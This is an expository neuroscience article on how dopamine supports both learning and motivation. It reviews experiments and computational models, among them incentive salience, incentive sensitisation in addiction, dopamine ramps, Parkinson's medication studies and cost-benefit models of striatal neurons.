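Temporal-difference learning changes a cue's stored value only when the animal experiences the cue. Suppose the strong salt is worth −1 to a normal rat and +1 to a salt-deficient one, and the learning rate is 0.5. After 50 pairings, the lever's stored value is very close to −1. The injections don't change this value, because the rat has no experience of the lever between the injections and the test. A rat that relied on the stored value would therefore back away from the lever the next day. If salt then followed the lever, the value would rise to 0 after the first good taste and to 0.5 after the second. The real rats approached the lever without needing these tastes first.

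Counting the rat's bodily condition as part of the state doesn't help much. "Lever while short of salt" would then be a state with no history, so its value would be zero, or negative if the rat generalised from what it knew. Neither value would make the rat run up and nibble the lever.

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) explain the result with a distinction from reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores how good or bad a cue is, but not which outcome made it so. A model-based learner stores what leads to what and works out values from this when it needs them. They propose that the rats had learned that the lever predicts intense saltiness, not only that the lever is bad, and that when it appeared, their brains evaluated saltiness according to what their bodies needed at that moment.

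Ordinary model-based planning would not quite be enough either. A planner that looks ahead to the salt still needs a value for it, and all of the rats' memories of this salt were bad. In some earlier experiments, salt-deficient rats did not return to an action that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt again while deficient. Dayan and Berridge suggest that cues can gain value more directly. In the simplest version, which goes back to Ivan Pavlov, the cue activates some of the brain's sensory machinery for the outcome itself. If a shortage of salt makes the taste of salt attractive, anything that calls up that taste can become attractive too. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang and colleagues, 2009) had already given a formula in which the animal's current state adjusts a cue's learned value.

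After long training, however, a cue for food can keep an animal working for that food even when the food has since been paired with illness. The cue seems to be acting through a stored value, and Dayan and Berridge accept that brains use both methods. But they also suggest another explanation: after long training, the cue may predict only "something tasty" rather than a particular food. Such a prediction could keep an animal working for a food it would reject on tasting it, much as the smell of cooking in the street can make a person hungry without their knowing what the dish is.

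### Addiction as wanting without liking

If bodily need can make a cue for disgusting salt attractive, a lasting change in the dopamine system might make cues for a drug much more attractive than the pleasure of taking it would justify. Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed this incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction in 1993. They wanted to explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and why some become addicted to drugs such as nicotine that give little pleasure.

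Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how repeated and intermittent use of a drug sensitises the dopamine system in vulnerable people, so that the drug and its cues provoke a larger response than before. The change can last for months or years after the person stops taking the drug. Because dopamine produces wanting and not liking, the person wants the drug more and more, even if it gives the same pleasure or less. The system overreacts to cues rather than being overactive all the time, so craving comes in bursts, which stress can make stronger.

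In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they chose them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge take this as wanting without conscious desire or pleasure. It could also be simple reinforcement of a button press, so the study is better evidence that people can pursue a drug without enjoying it than it is for incentive salience in particular.

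The main rival theory holds that addicts take drugs to escape the distress of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but point out that relapse often happens without distress and that cocaine withdrawal can be fairly mild. Some researchers have found fewer D2 dopamine receptors in brain scans of people with addictions, and infer that addicts have too little dopamine activity rather than too much. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may cause the loss of receptors, and that a laboratory without the usual drug paraphernalia may suppress the sensitised response. For the second point, they cite flight attendants who smoke, and who typically start to crave a cigarette only towards the end of a long flight. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test, since a weak response in the scanner no longer counts clearly against it.

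### What liking might be for

If wanting gets an animal to the food, it is not obvious why the animal should also have a separate system for liking. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that liking is a quick guess at what a reward will turn out to be worth. Survival depends on how nutritious a food is, but digestion takes time. By the time signals from the gut reach the brain, the animal has done many other things, and it is hard to tell which of them led to the nutrients. Taste is immediate, and sweet things usually contain energy, so a sweet taste can reward the animal for its choice long before the sugar reaches the blood.

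The danger is that an animal could learn to live on sweet things that contain no energy. Dayan avoids this with a technique from machine learning called potential-based shaping. It adds a term to the prediction error from temporal-difference learning, here without discounting:

δ = r + [φ(next state) − φ(current state)] + V(next state) − V(current state)

In Dayan's model, r is the gut's signal of the food's nutritional value, and φ (phi) is an estimate of that value based on taste. When the animal tastes something sweet, φ rises and produces an immediate positive error. When the gut's signal is due, φ falls back to zero, which subtracts the same amount from the error. If the food is as nourishing as it tasted, r cancels the fall and there is no error. If the food has no nutritional value, the error is negative and the animal learns to value the food less. Dayan compares liking to a loan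 that the later signal has to repay.

Dayan simulated three flavours. One was as nourishing as it was sweet, and the simulated animal learned its value quickly. Another was nourishing but not sweet, and its value rose slowly but ended up the highest. The third was very sweet but not nourishing, so its value rose quickly and then fell to zero. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction, but experiments that send one substance to the mouth and another to the stomach suggest that the gut's signals have more influence than the mouth's on how much animals go on to eat. The gut's signals reach the dopamine system through the vagus nerve. Dopamine neurons also respond to sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, as expected if the guess from taste feeds into the prediction error.

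Dayan's "wanting" is closer to a learned value than Berridge's is. On its own, Dayan's model explains how an animal learns which foods are worth pursuing, but not why the Dead Sea rats ran to the lever before the salt had done them any good. It does explain why animals usually want what they like, and why wanting determines what they do when the two differ. It also fits the finding that when animals learn what a food does for them, their pursuit of it changes more than their pleasure in its taste.

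## Does dopamine change behaviour in the moment?

The Dead Sea rats began to want salt before they could learn that it was good, but nobody altered their dopamine during the test. The experiments on dopamine-depleted rats can't settle the question either, because the loss lasts for weeks, which gives learning time to affect motivation. A better test is to change dopamine for about half a second and see whether the animal acts differently before it can learn anything.

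Joshua Berke's laboratory, then at the University of Michigan, published such a test in 2016. Each trial began when a hole in the chamber wall lit up. The rat could put its nose in the hole, hold still for about a second until it heard a burst of noise, and then poke its nose into a hole to the left or right. Each side had a 10, 50 or 90% chance of producing a sugar pellet, and these chances changed occasionally without warning. On rewarded trials the food hopper clicked, and the rat crossed the chamber to collect its pellet.

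The rat's choice of side showed what it had learned about the odds of reward, and the time it took to begin after the light came on showed how motivated it was to work. Rats began sooner when recent trials had brought more reward.

The researchers first sampled fluid from the nucleus accumbens minute by minute. Of the 19 chemicals they measured, dopamine followed the recent rate of reward most closely, although the relationship accounted for only 15% of the variation. They then used electrodes that detect changes in dopamine within tenths of a second. Dopamine rose in steps as the rat entered the first hole, heard the noise, heard the click and went to the food. In all six rats, dopamine matched the value V from temporal-difference learning better than it matched the error δ.

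Value (V) and prediction error (δ) are hard to tell apart, because a sudden rise in value is itself an error. The researchers separated them by comparing pairs of winning trials in quick succession. If a rat has won little lately, the first click is a big surprise and the second a smaller one, so a pure error signal should peak lower the second time. A value signal should reach the same peak both times, because a pellet two seconds away is worth the same on either trial, but it should start the second trial from a higher level because the rat now expects more. The recordings matched the pattern for value. Researchers usually measure each trial against its own starting level, which hides a change in that level between trials.

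### Half a second of extra dopamine

The Michigan group then stimulated dopamine neurons with half a second of light pulses on 30% of trials. They chose a strength that raised dopamine about as much as an unexpected reward does.

When the pulses came with the starting light and the rat was not already waiting by the holes, the median time to begin fell from 2.64 seconds to 2.16. The rats were more likely to set off at any given moment, but they did not run to the hole any faster, and the pulses did not affect which side they chose on the next trial. When the pulses came as the rat poked a side hole, it was more likely to pick that side again next time, whether or not it had won a pellet, but it was no quicker to begin. Suppressing the neurons at the starting light made the rats slower to set off, and suppressing them at the side poke made the rats less likely to repeat their choice.

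Learning is unlikely to explain the quicker start, because it came within a second or two of the pulses, on the same trial. But rats that were already waiting by the holes took slightly longer to respond with the extra dopamine, 0.61 seconds instead of 0.45, apparently because the stimulation sometimes made them turn their heads or bodies first.

### Release without firing

In *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019) tested whether dopamine release in the striatum simply follows the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, as researchers often assume. They used a nearly identical task, also in Berke's laboratory, and recorded the firing of 27 dopamine neurons in the part of the ventral tegmental area that supplies dopamine to the core of the nucleus accumbens. They also measured dopamine release in the core, using a protein that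 glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it.

Dopamine neuron firing and dopamine release changed together when something surprising happened. The click of the hopper set off a burst of firing and a jump in release, both larger when the rat had been winning less. But the neurons fired at the same rate whether rewards were frequent or scarce, while release was higher when rewards were frequent. When the rat waited more than two seconds before starting a trial, release rose just before it reached the hole in all ten sets of recordings, but firing did not. The burst of firing at the beginning of the trial followed the light, not the rat's approach.

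Mohebi and colleagues conclude that bursts of firing by dopamine cells support learning, while local control of dopamine release in the accumbens drives motivation. Other cells near the dopamine fibres can make them release dopamine without a signal from the midbrain. The same laboratory later identified cells that release the chemical acetylcholine as one likely source of this local control (Mohebi, Collins and colleagues, 2023, *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation*).

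The 2019 study could not rule out that dopamine neurons it had missed were responsible, but argued that this was unlikely because nobody had reported dopamine cells whose firing followed value. But in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity...*, Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues (2021) found that activity in the cell bodies of mouse dopamine neurons, in both midbrain areas, rose slowly before a rewarded movement. They used a different task and measured calcium, which is only an indirect sign of firing. Still, their result makes it less certain that motivational dopamine arises independently of the midbrain.

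### Dopamine ramps

When an animal approaches a reward it knows about, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens often rises over several seconds. Researchers call this a ramp, and it is hard to explain if dopamine signals only prediction errors.

Suppose a rat runs along a familiar track towards food worth 1, with a discount factor γ of 0.8. The values at the last four positions before the food are 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. Value rises with each step, but the prediction error stays at zero. For the first step, for example, the error is 0.8 × 0.64 − 0.512 = 0. If dopamine still ramps up in a well-trained rat, it looks like a signal of value that could keep the rat running.

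Defenders of the prediction-error theory have several replies. *Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation* (Kato and Morita, 2016) assumes that stored values decay. Each position then turns out slightly better than the rat remembers, so a small positive error returns on every run. If all values fade by the same proportion, the highest values, which are those closest to the food, lose the most, so the errors are largest there. In simulations, forgetting also made the animals reach the goal faster, because it sustained the errors.

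Another explanation is that the animal has two estimates of value, one stored through slow learning and one that it works out from its knowledge of the route. If the brain uses the worked-out estimate for the next position but only the stored value for the current one, the error will grow towards the reward until the stored values catch up. Ramps should therefore fade with long training in a stable setting. They did fade in mice running between rewards at the two ends of a track, and they came back when the researchers changed the rewards. If the ramps signalled value, they should not have faded, because the food was still worth just as much.

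The teleportation experiment also counts against a pure value signal, which should have stayed high after a forward jump instead of peaking briefly.

Mohebi and colleagues reply that in their rats, ramps grew over a short run of wins while the response to the click shrank. If both were ordinary prediction errors, one might expect both to shrink as the rat came to expect more. This is a good argument against simple versions of the error theory, but a weaker one against the version with two estimates. In that version, a win can immediately raise the worked-out value, and therefore the next ramp, while the stored value lags behind.

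Dopamine ramps could affect behaviour as they happen even if they are prediction errors, so the more relevant evidence is what animals do when a ramp is steep, shallow or absent.

Hamilos and colleagues trained mice to wait at least 3.3 seconds after a cue before licking for juice. Nothing told the mice when the time was up, so they licked early on some trials and late on others. Dopamine neurons became steadily more active during the wait, quickly before early licks and slowly before late ones, and their activity reached nearly the same level by the time the mouse licked. When the researchers stimulated the neurons during the wait, the mice tended to lick earlier, though not immediately. When they inhibited the neurons, the mice licked later. As with the Michigan rats, dopamine seems to have changed how likely the animals were to start moving at each moment, without forcing them to move.

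However, animals can work hard without a dopamine ramp. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes mice that ran down a virtual hallway for sugar. Ramps appeared when the breaks between runs were short but not when they were long. The mice reached a similarly high speed before the reward in both cases.

### Patients on and off medication

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and many patients take levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine. This lets researchers test the same person with more or less dopamine. In an early experiment, patients on their medication seemed to learn better from wins than from losses, and patients off it seemed to do the reverse. *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* points out that this difference was absent during learning and appeared only afterwards, when patients chose between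 symbols without being told whether they were right. Dopamine might therefore have changed how patients used what they had learned, rather than the learning itself.

In 2012 researchers at University College London separated the two stages by having some patients learn without medication and then take the test with it. Having the drug while learning made no difference, but patients who had it during the test chose correctly more often. A possible reason is that, in brain scans during the test, activity in the accumbens and part of the frontal cortex reflected the symbols' learned values only in patients on medication. *Decomposing effects of dopaminergic medication in Parkinson's disease on probabilistic action selection* (2012) used an adapted version of the earlier experiment and also concluded that the drug's different effects on choices learned from wins and from losses came from its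 effect on performance.

The result has not replicated well. Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson’s disease*, taught 18 patients on or off medication and tested them a day later, again on or off. Medication at either stage did not affect how well patients chose what had won or avoided what had lost. Two further experiments without the day's delay also showed no effect. Patients who had learned without medication did lose accuracy overnight, so dopamine may help preserve a memory after learning.

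A review of many such studies, *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson’s disease and its relationship with dopamine state*, found that patients on medication learned from reward more slowly than healthy people, by 0.45 standard deviations. For patients off medication, the difference was 0.28 and not statistically significant. Only four studies compared the same patients on and off medication, and together they showed no clear effect. The London experiment therefore shows well how to separate learning from performance, but it is weak evidence about which of them dopamine affects.

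Dopamine drugs can also lead some patients to gamble, shop or eat compulsively, which doctors call impulse-control disorders. This happens especially with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors, and it often stops when doctors reduce the dose. Increased wanting is a natural explanation, since the drug seems to make a reward hard to resist without making it more enjoyable. But patients take the drug every day for months, so learning could be responsible too. For example, a drug that keeps dopamine receptors active might mask the dips in dopamine that would normally teach a gambler to stop after losing.

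The same review offers some evidence against the learning explanation. It covers 16 studies that compared reinforcement learning in patients with and without psychiatric symptoms, 11 of which looked at impulse-control disorders. A pooled analysis of nine studies found no significant difference. However, the laboratory tasks may not capture what happens in a casino.

*The role of dopamine in dynamic effort-reward integration* provides more direct evidence that dopamine affects motivation in humans. Volunteers who had taken levodopa applied more force when pursuing large rewards, without being aware of it. But levodopa acts for hours, so neither this result nor compulsive gambling shows whether brief changes in dopamine influence behaviour.

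### How hard does the animal press?

Animals need enough background dopamine to work for rewards. The review *Neurochemical drivers of effort* adds to Salamone's evidence with experiments in which rats short of dopamine became less willing to climb a barrier for a larger reward. Researchers disagree about whether dopamine also has to rise and fall from second to second.

In *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions* (2025), Liu, Melani and colleagues tested this for a single movement. They trained mice to push a weighted lever about 4 millimetres with the left front paw, and rewarded each push that went far enough with a drop of water. "Vigour" here means the speed and size of the push.

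The researchers first destroyed the dopamine neurons on one side of the brain. Mice that lost the neurons on the right side, which controls the left paw, pushed weakly and slowly. Mice that lost those on the left did much better. The first group still drank as much water as before, so they had not just lost interest in it. Levodopa temporarily restored their pushes. Measurements after such damage showed that levodopa raised the steady level of dopamine but did not bring back its rapid changes, so a steady supply was evidently enough for a forceful push.

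Liu and colleagues recorded dopamine in the outer part of the striatum across 1,702 pushes by undamaged mice. On average, dopamine dipped slightly during a push, and it was no higher during faster pushes. In the inner part of the upper striatum, dopamine ramped up before a push, but the size of the ramp also predicted vigour poorly.

The researchers then inhibited dopamine neurons for two seconds in one group of mice and stimulated them for one second in another, on about 30% of trials. Neither changed how fast or how far the mice pushed. The stimulation was strong enough to drive learning, because the same mice learned to poke their noses into a hole that triggered it. The mice were also able to push harder, because they pushed faster and further when the researchers raised the distance needed for a reward by 10%.

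Nicolas Tritsch, the study's senior author, compares dopamine to "engine oil" in Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Acts as a Movement Support System, Not a Speed Controller*. An engine needs oil to run, but the oil doesn't set its speed.

An earlier study of genetically altered mice found a similar result for movement, but not for reward. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine dynamics are dispensable for movement but promote reward responses*, removed a protein that dopamine neurons need for fast release. The mice could still start moving, but the loss impaired their reward-oriented behaviour. A summary from Harvard Medical School, where the work took place, likewise attributes the start of movement to slow dopamine, and behaviour related to motivation and learning to fast dopamine. Because these mice lacked fast release throughout the experiment, the result does not show whether the missing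 bursts would have motivated them immediately or taught them something useful earlier.

Liu and colleagues' result is compatible with a motivational role for dopamine. They accept that raising dopamine can make animals act more often or begin sooner, as stimulation did in the Michigan rats and in the mice waiting to lick. Neither of those experiments showed that dopamine made a movement stronger once it had begun, and the Michigan rats approached the hole at their usual speed. The three experiments can all be right if brief changes in dopamine influence whether and when an animal acts but have little effect on how forcefully it moves.

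The negative result also has limits. Liu and colleagues measured the average signal from a fairly large patch of striatum, so they could have missed very local bursts. They also used one well-practised movement with the same reward each time, which gave the mice little reason to reconsider how much each push was worth. The researchers accept that repeated bursts of dopamine can teach an animal to move faster or slower.

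### Dopamine that follows force

Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They held the mice's heads still, gave them cues followed by rewards, and used force sensors to detect movements too small to see. Some dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area responded when a mouse pushed forwards and others when it pushed backwards, whether or not it was expecting a reward.

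Bakhurin and colleagues report that the force mice exert and their licking fully account for the dopamine responses that other researchers attribute to prediction errors, including how these responses vary with a reward's size and probability and what happens when a reward doesn't arrive. For example, a mouse that doesn't get an expected drop of juice may pull back or stop licking, and dopamine might fall because of that change in movement. Stimulating or inhibiting the dopamine neurons changed the force the mice exerted in the moment but didn't affect learning.

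The recordings are a good reason not to assume that a mouse held by the head is doing nothing, but we can't tell from them which explanation is right. A mouse that expects a large reward will probably lean forwards and lick more, so a signal that follows either its movements or its expectations will seem to follow both.

The stimulation results are more direct evidence about cause, but they conflict with other experiments on both learning and force. Rats learned about a blocked cue when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons, and the Michigan rats repeated choices that were followed by stimulation. So the claim that dopamine does not affect learning looks too strong, even if it holds for the learning that Bakhurin and colleagues measured. The conflict with Liu and colleagues over force is harder to judge. One group measured how hard a mouse pushed with its body around the time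 of a cue or reward, and the other measured a deliberate movement of one paw, so dopamine could affect the first and not the second.

Some supporters of the prediction-error theory now accept part of this argument. Hennig and colleagues, including Naoshige Uchida, reanalysed data on animals' responses to cues. Their findings fit a model in which the error changes both what the animal learns and, directly, how strongly it responds. Dopamine is still a prediction error in that model, but it can affect behaviour within the same trial.

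### Surprise in the middle of a reach

Surprise seems to have this immediate effect in people. In *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, Korbisch and Ahmed (2026) asked volunteers to reach 10 centimetres to a target and back, and told them how often each target would be rewarded (0, 33, 66 or 100% of trials). The reward, a yellow flash and a high-pitched tone, came as volunteers reached the target, so the return movement showed how they responded to getting or missing it.

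Korbisch and Ahmed found that people reached faster for targets that were more likely to give a reward. On the way back, their speed depended on the prediction error. A reward at the 33% target gave an error of about +0.66 and made the return relatively fast, while missing one at the 66% target gave about −0.66 and made it relatively slow. The difference appeared 212 milliseconds after the feedback and was small. Between the most negative and most positive errors, the top speed of the return changed by a little under 4% of the top speed on the way out. The reward itself had no separate effect once the prediction error was taken into account.

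In a second experiment, people had to discover the odds for themselves. At first they reached equally fast for every target, but as they learned, they sped up for the better ones. People whose speed depended more on the odds also tended to choose the better target more often when later given a choice.

We would expect this pattern if dopamine's error signal directly affected movement, but Korbisch and Ahmed did not measure or alter dopamine. Other parts of the brain also respond to surprise and could have adjusted the return movement. The experiment shows that a prediction error, or something very like it, can affect a movement already under way. This doesn't contradict the findings of Liu and colleagues, who changed dopamine but gave the mice no surprise of this kind.

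### An effect that outlasts the burst

In all these experiments, a change counts as motivation if it is immediate and as learning if it lasts. A 2025 preprint, *A mechanism linking dopamine’s roles in reinforcement, movement and motivation*, reports an effect that fits neither category neatly. In a task where animals had to time their own movements, a single burst of dopamine changed when they moved on the next trial. Larger bursts led to earlier movements and smaller bursts to later ones, whether the bursts were natural or caused by the researchers.

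These animals moved earlier after a large burst of dopamine, as though it had reset their general readiness to move. Ordinary reinforcement should instead make an animal repeat whatever it did just before the burst, so one that had moved after four seconds should aim for four seconds again. The preprint argues that the change in timing was too quick and too easy to reverse to come from gradual strengthening of synapses, and suggests that dopamine altered how excitable the neurons were.

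If this is right, some of what looks like motivation in the moment may be left over from the previous reward. An animal that has just been rewarded would be quick to start again because the last burst of dopamine had made it readier to move, even if dopamine had no new effect at the start of the trial. This idea would seem to predict that the Michigan rats would begin the next trial sooner after stimulation at the moment of choice, but they did not. The two groups used different tasks, and may have affected different parts of the striatum. A lasting reset alone also cannot explain why the Michigan rats set off sooner on the same trial when the extra dopamine came with the starting light.

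## How can one chemical both teach and motivate?

Dopamine can both strengthen a striatal neuron's synapses and make the neuron fire more readily. Berke asks what determines which effect a given rise in dopamine has.

An unexpected cue for food gives an animal something to learn and a reason to set off, so a single burst of dopamine could usefully both teach and motivate. But an animal running a familiar route to food has good reason to keep going and almost nothing to learn. If the dopamine that kept it running also acted as a positive prediction error, the animal would value the route more after every run, even though the food was never better than expected.

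Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could prevent this confusion or make it harmless, and more than one of them could be right.

### A slow signal and a fast one

A common answer is that brief bursts of dopamine drive learning, while its slowly changing background level, called tonic dopamine, controls how energetically the animal acts. In *Tonic dopamine*, Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) proposed a mathematical theory of this idea, in which tonic dopamine represents the average reward rate, R. This is the reward the animal earns per second, minus a penalty for effort. The higher R is, the more reward the animal loses by dawdling, so R measures what they call the "cost of sloth".

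Their simulated rat chooses an action and also how long to take over it, t. Acting quickly takes effort, which costs C/t, where C is a constant for that action. Taking time costs R × t, the reward the rat could have earned meanwhile. The total is:

cost = C/t + R × t

The cost is lowest where its slope, −C/t² + R, is zero, so the best delay is t = √(C/R).

Suppose C is 4. If R is 1, the best delay is 2 seconds, at a total cost of 4, while a delay of 1 or 4 seconds would cost 5. If R quadruples to 4, the best delay halves to 1 second. The reward for the particular action does not appear in the formula, so a high R should speed up everything the rat does, including grooming. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry rats are jumpy, since food is worth more to a hungry rat and this raises R.

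To imitate a loss of dopamine, the simulation cut R by 60% and left everything the rat had learned unchanged. According to the formula, this should make the rat's delays about 58% longer. The simulated rat pressed a lever much less when each pellet required 16 presses, but only slightly less when it required one. Real rats with dopamine damage in the nucleus accumbens show a similar pattern. The simulated rat took longer over each press in both cases, but a rat that gets a pellet for every press spends most of the session eating, so slower pressing has little effect on its total number of presses.

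The brain might get this slow signal by averaging the fast one. *Safety out of control*, a paper on dopamine and defence, points out that prediction errors and rewards have the same average rate. In the earlier light-and-juice example, the errors in each rewarded trial add up to 1 both before learning, when the juice produces the error, and afterwards, when the light does. But Niv and colleagues doubt that averaging is enough, because a rat that has just become hungry should speed up before it has collected any food to average.

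Experiments on people give mixed support to the theory that dopamine affects vigour through the cost of lost time. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a study by Beierholm and colleagues in which volunteers responded faster when the average reward rate was higher, and this effect was stronger on levodopa than on a placebo. According to *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales*, patients with Parkinson's disease move slowly even when moving faster would earn them more, as though they underestimated the cost of time. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) found that dopamine affected vigour in healthy volunteers without acting through this cost.

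Berke has more basic objections to the idea that a slow dopamine signal carries motivation. The background firing of dopamine neurons does not change with motivation. Some researchers suggest that the number of active neurons changes instead, but nobody has reported dopamine neurons switching between silence and activity in healthy, undrugged animals. The main evidence for a slow signal came from sampling brain fluid over many minutes, which would make any signal look slow. When Berke's laboratory sampled every minute, dopamine fluctuated as fast as the researchers could measure it.

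The timing experiments also count against a strict division by speed, since half a second of extra dopamine made rats start work sooner. Niv and colleagues allow that a burst might increase vigour by briefly raising the background level, but then a receiving cell could no longer distinguish the two messages by their speed. Their formula may still be right about how fast an animal should act, even if slow changes in dopamine do not report R.

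### The prediction error as a push

Samuel McClure, Nathaniel Daw and Read Montague proposed in 2003 that the prediction error both updates stored values and biases the animal towards whichever action is expected to bring an improvement. Niv and colleagues explain how this could produce differences in speed. The animal repeatedly decides whether to move or do nothing, and a larger error makes it more likely to move. For example, a rat that steps forward in eight out of ten such decisions will cover ground twice as fast as one that steps forward in four.

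On this account, every burst both teaches and motivates, so the receiving cell does not have to distinguish between two messages. This fits Berke's report that when dopamine neurons respond more strongly to a cue to move, the animal reacts faster on that same trial. It would also explain why people in Korbisch and Ahmed's experiment sped up or slowed down mid-reach after a surprise.

However, animals also work hard for rewards they fully expect, when a simple prediction error should be close to zero. The Dead Sea salt experiment is also a problem for the account from McClure's group because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out, that account equates wanting with a value learned through past errors.

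### Rescaling what the animal has learned

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* instead keeps the learned value fixed and lets the animal's present state adjust it. The adjustment is a number, κ (kappa), which stands for hunger, thirst, salt deficiency or the effect of a drug on the dopamine system. It equals 1 if the animal's state is the same as during training. It rises above 1 when the animal needs the reward more and falls below 1 when it needs it less. If r is the learned value of the reward, its present value is usually:

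present value = κ × r

For example, sugar with a learned value of 2 would be worth 6 to a very hungry rat with a κ of 3, and 1 to a well-fed rat with a κ of 0.5. But multiplication fails for the Dead Sea salt. If the salt has a learned value of −1, a κ of 3 makes it −3, so needing salt would make it more repulsive. Allowing κ to be negative would make the salt attractive, but it would also reverse the order of different salt solutions, so the one that the rat had disliked most would become its favourite. The model therefore has a second formula for rewards that change from bad to good, or from good to bad:

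present value = r + log κ

With a κ of 10, this adds about 2.3 (using natural logarithms), so the salt rises from −1 to 1.3. All the solutions rise by the same amount and keep their order.

Using one formula for some rewards and another for others looks arbitrary. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) shows that multiplication is enough if the brain stores a reward's good and bad features separately. In its example, a strong salt solution scores 1 for supplying salt and −1 for the danger of too much salt in the blood, while a moderate solution scores 0.5 for salt and 0 for danger. With a weight of 1 on salt and 2 on danger, the strong solution is worth 1 − 2 = −1. If salt deficiency raises the weight on salt to 3, the strong solution is worth 3 − 2 = 1, which makes it attractive, but less so than the moderate solution,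 at 1.5. Smith and Read chose these numbers to show that the idea could work, so it still needs an experimental test.

Researchers taught rats that one cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. In the original model, κ multiplies only the reward that immediately follows a cue. If the sugar is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the first cue has a value of 0.9, whatever κ is, and the second has a value of κ. A drug that doubles κ should therefore make the second cue twice as attractive and leave the first unchanged.

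The researchers recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. In untreated rats, these neurons responded most strongly to the first cue, as expected of a prediction-error signal. Their activity shifted towards the second cue after repeated large doses of amphetamine and a month's break, or with a fresh dose during the test. The shift appeared from the first presentations, before the rats could have relearned anything. The model's developers acknowledge that this test depends on the first cue being the most informative and the second the most wanted.

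In a related experiment, researchers injected amphetamine directly into the nucleus accumbens. The rats then pressed more than usual on a lever that had once earned them sugar, but only during a cue for sugar, not between cues or during an irrelevant one. This is hard to explain if dopamine only signals an average reward rate, because the drug should then have made the rats press faster all the time.

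The κ model explains motivation better than it answers Berke's question. In the model, changes in the animal's state don't alter stored values, but the model doesn't explain why a burst of dopamine that raises κ would leave those values unchanged when other bursts change them. Its developers also consider it unfinished, partly because it doesn't determine what an animal with several needs will want most.

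### Weighing benefits against costs

Collins and Frank (2014), in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*, bring learning and motivation into a single model. They start from the two main types of striatal neuron. Dopamine excites D1 neurons, which promote actions, and inhibits D2 neurons, which oppose them. In the model, D1 neurons store an action's benefits and D2 neurons store its costs. "Cost" here includes effort, punishment and failing to get a reward. When the animal chooses, it gives each action a score:

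score = b × benefit − c × cost

More dopamine raises b and lowers c. Suppose a rat has learned that climbing a barrier for food has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 2:

| Dopamine at the moment of choice | b | c | Score for climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| Low | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

The score for climbing has fallen from +2 to −2 without the rat learning or forgetting anything. Suppose the rat could also walk to a smaller meal, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. With high dopamine, this option scores 1.25, which is less than +2, so the rat climbs. With low dopamine, it scores −0.25, which is better than −2, so the rat walks to the smaller meal.

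Rats short of dopamine choose the easy meal in such experiments, but Niv and colleagues attribute this instead to weaker learning signals, which make the larger meal seem less worth the climb after a few trials. They predict that on the first trial after losing dopamine, a rat should still choose the larger meal but approach the barrier more slowly. In Collins and Frank's model, the rat's choice can change on that first trial.

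The model answers Berke's question with timing. Dopamine present during a choice changes how much benefits and costs count, while dopamine that arrives with the outcome changes the stored weights. After the outcome, the prediction error δ updates them at a learning rate α:

new benefit = benefit + α × benefit × δ

new cost = cost − α × cost × δ

A good surprise therefore raises the benefit weight and lowers the cost weight, and a disappointment does the opposite. Because each change is proportional to the existing weight, repeated good surprises of the same size raise the benefit weight by more each time. If the weight starts at 1 and α is 0.1, two prediction errors of +1 raise it first to 1.1 and then to 1.21. Over many trials, the benefit weights become good at distinguishing between actions that are usually rewarded, and the cost weights become good at distinguishing between actions that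 are rarely rewarded.

Experiments that stimulated these neurons support the division by timing. In one that Collins and Frank describe, researchers stimulated the neurons just after mice chose an action. Stimulating D1 neurons made the mice repeat the action later, and stimulating D2 neurons made them avoid it. In another experiment, researchers stimulated neurons on one side of the brain during the choice itself. D1 stimulation made the animals more likely to choose the side opposite the stimulation, and D2 stimulation made them less likely to. The effect depended on which side had recently been rewarded, so the stimulation was not simply forcing a movement.

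In *Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine*, Frank (2025) reviews evidence that stimulating D2 neurons during a choice made risk-seeking rodents pick the safe option, so the stimulation did more than suppress movement. Frank reports that dopamine drugs make people better at telling apart options rewarded 80% and 70% of the time, but worse at telling apart those rewarded 20% and 30% of the time. He says researchers have replicated such patterns more than ten times, even when people take the drug only after learning. But Grogan and colleagues found no such effect of medication during the test, so the human evidence for an immediate effect is weaker than the evidence from stimulating animals' neurons. Frank acknowledges that the role of D2 neurons in avoiding costs is still controversial.

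Separating the two effects by timing also does not make them independent. In a study that Collins and Frank cite, rodents practised a motor skill while a drug blocked their dopamine, and performed badly. After the drug wore off, they learned the skill more slowly than both animals that had never tried it and animals that had received the drug without practising. Low dopamine seems to have taught them to avoid the movements they needed.

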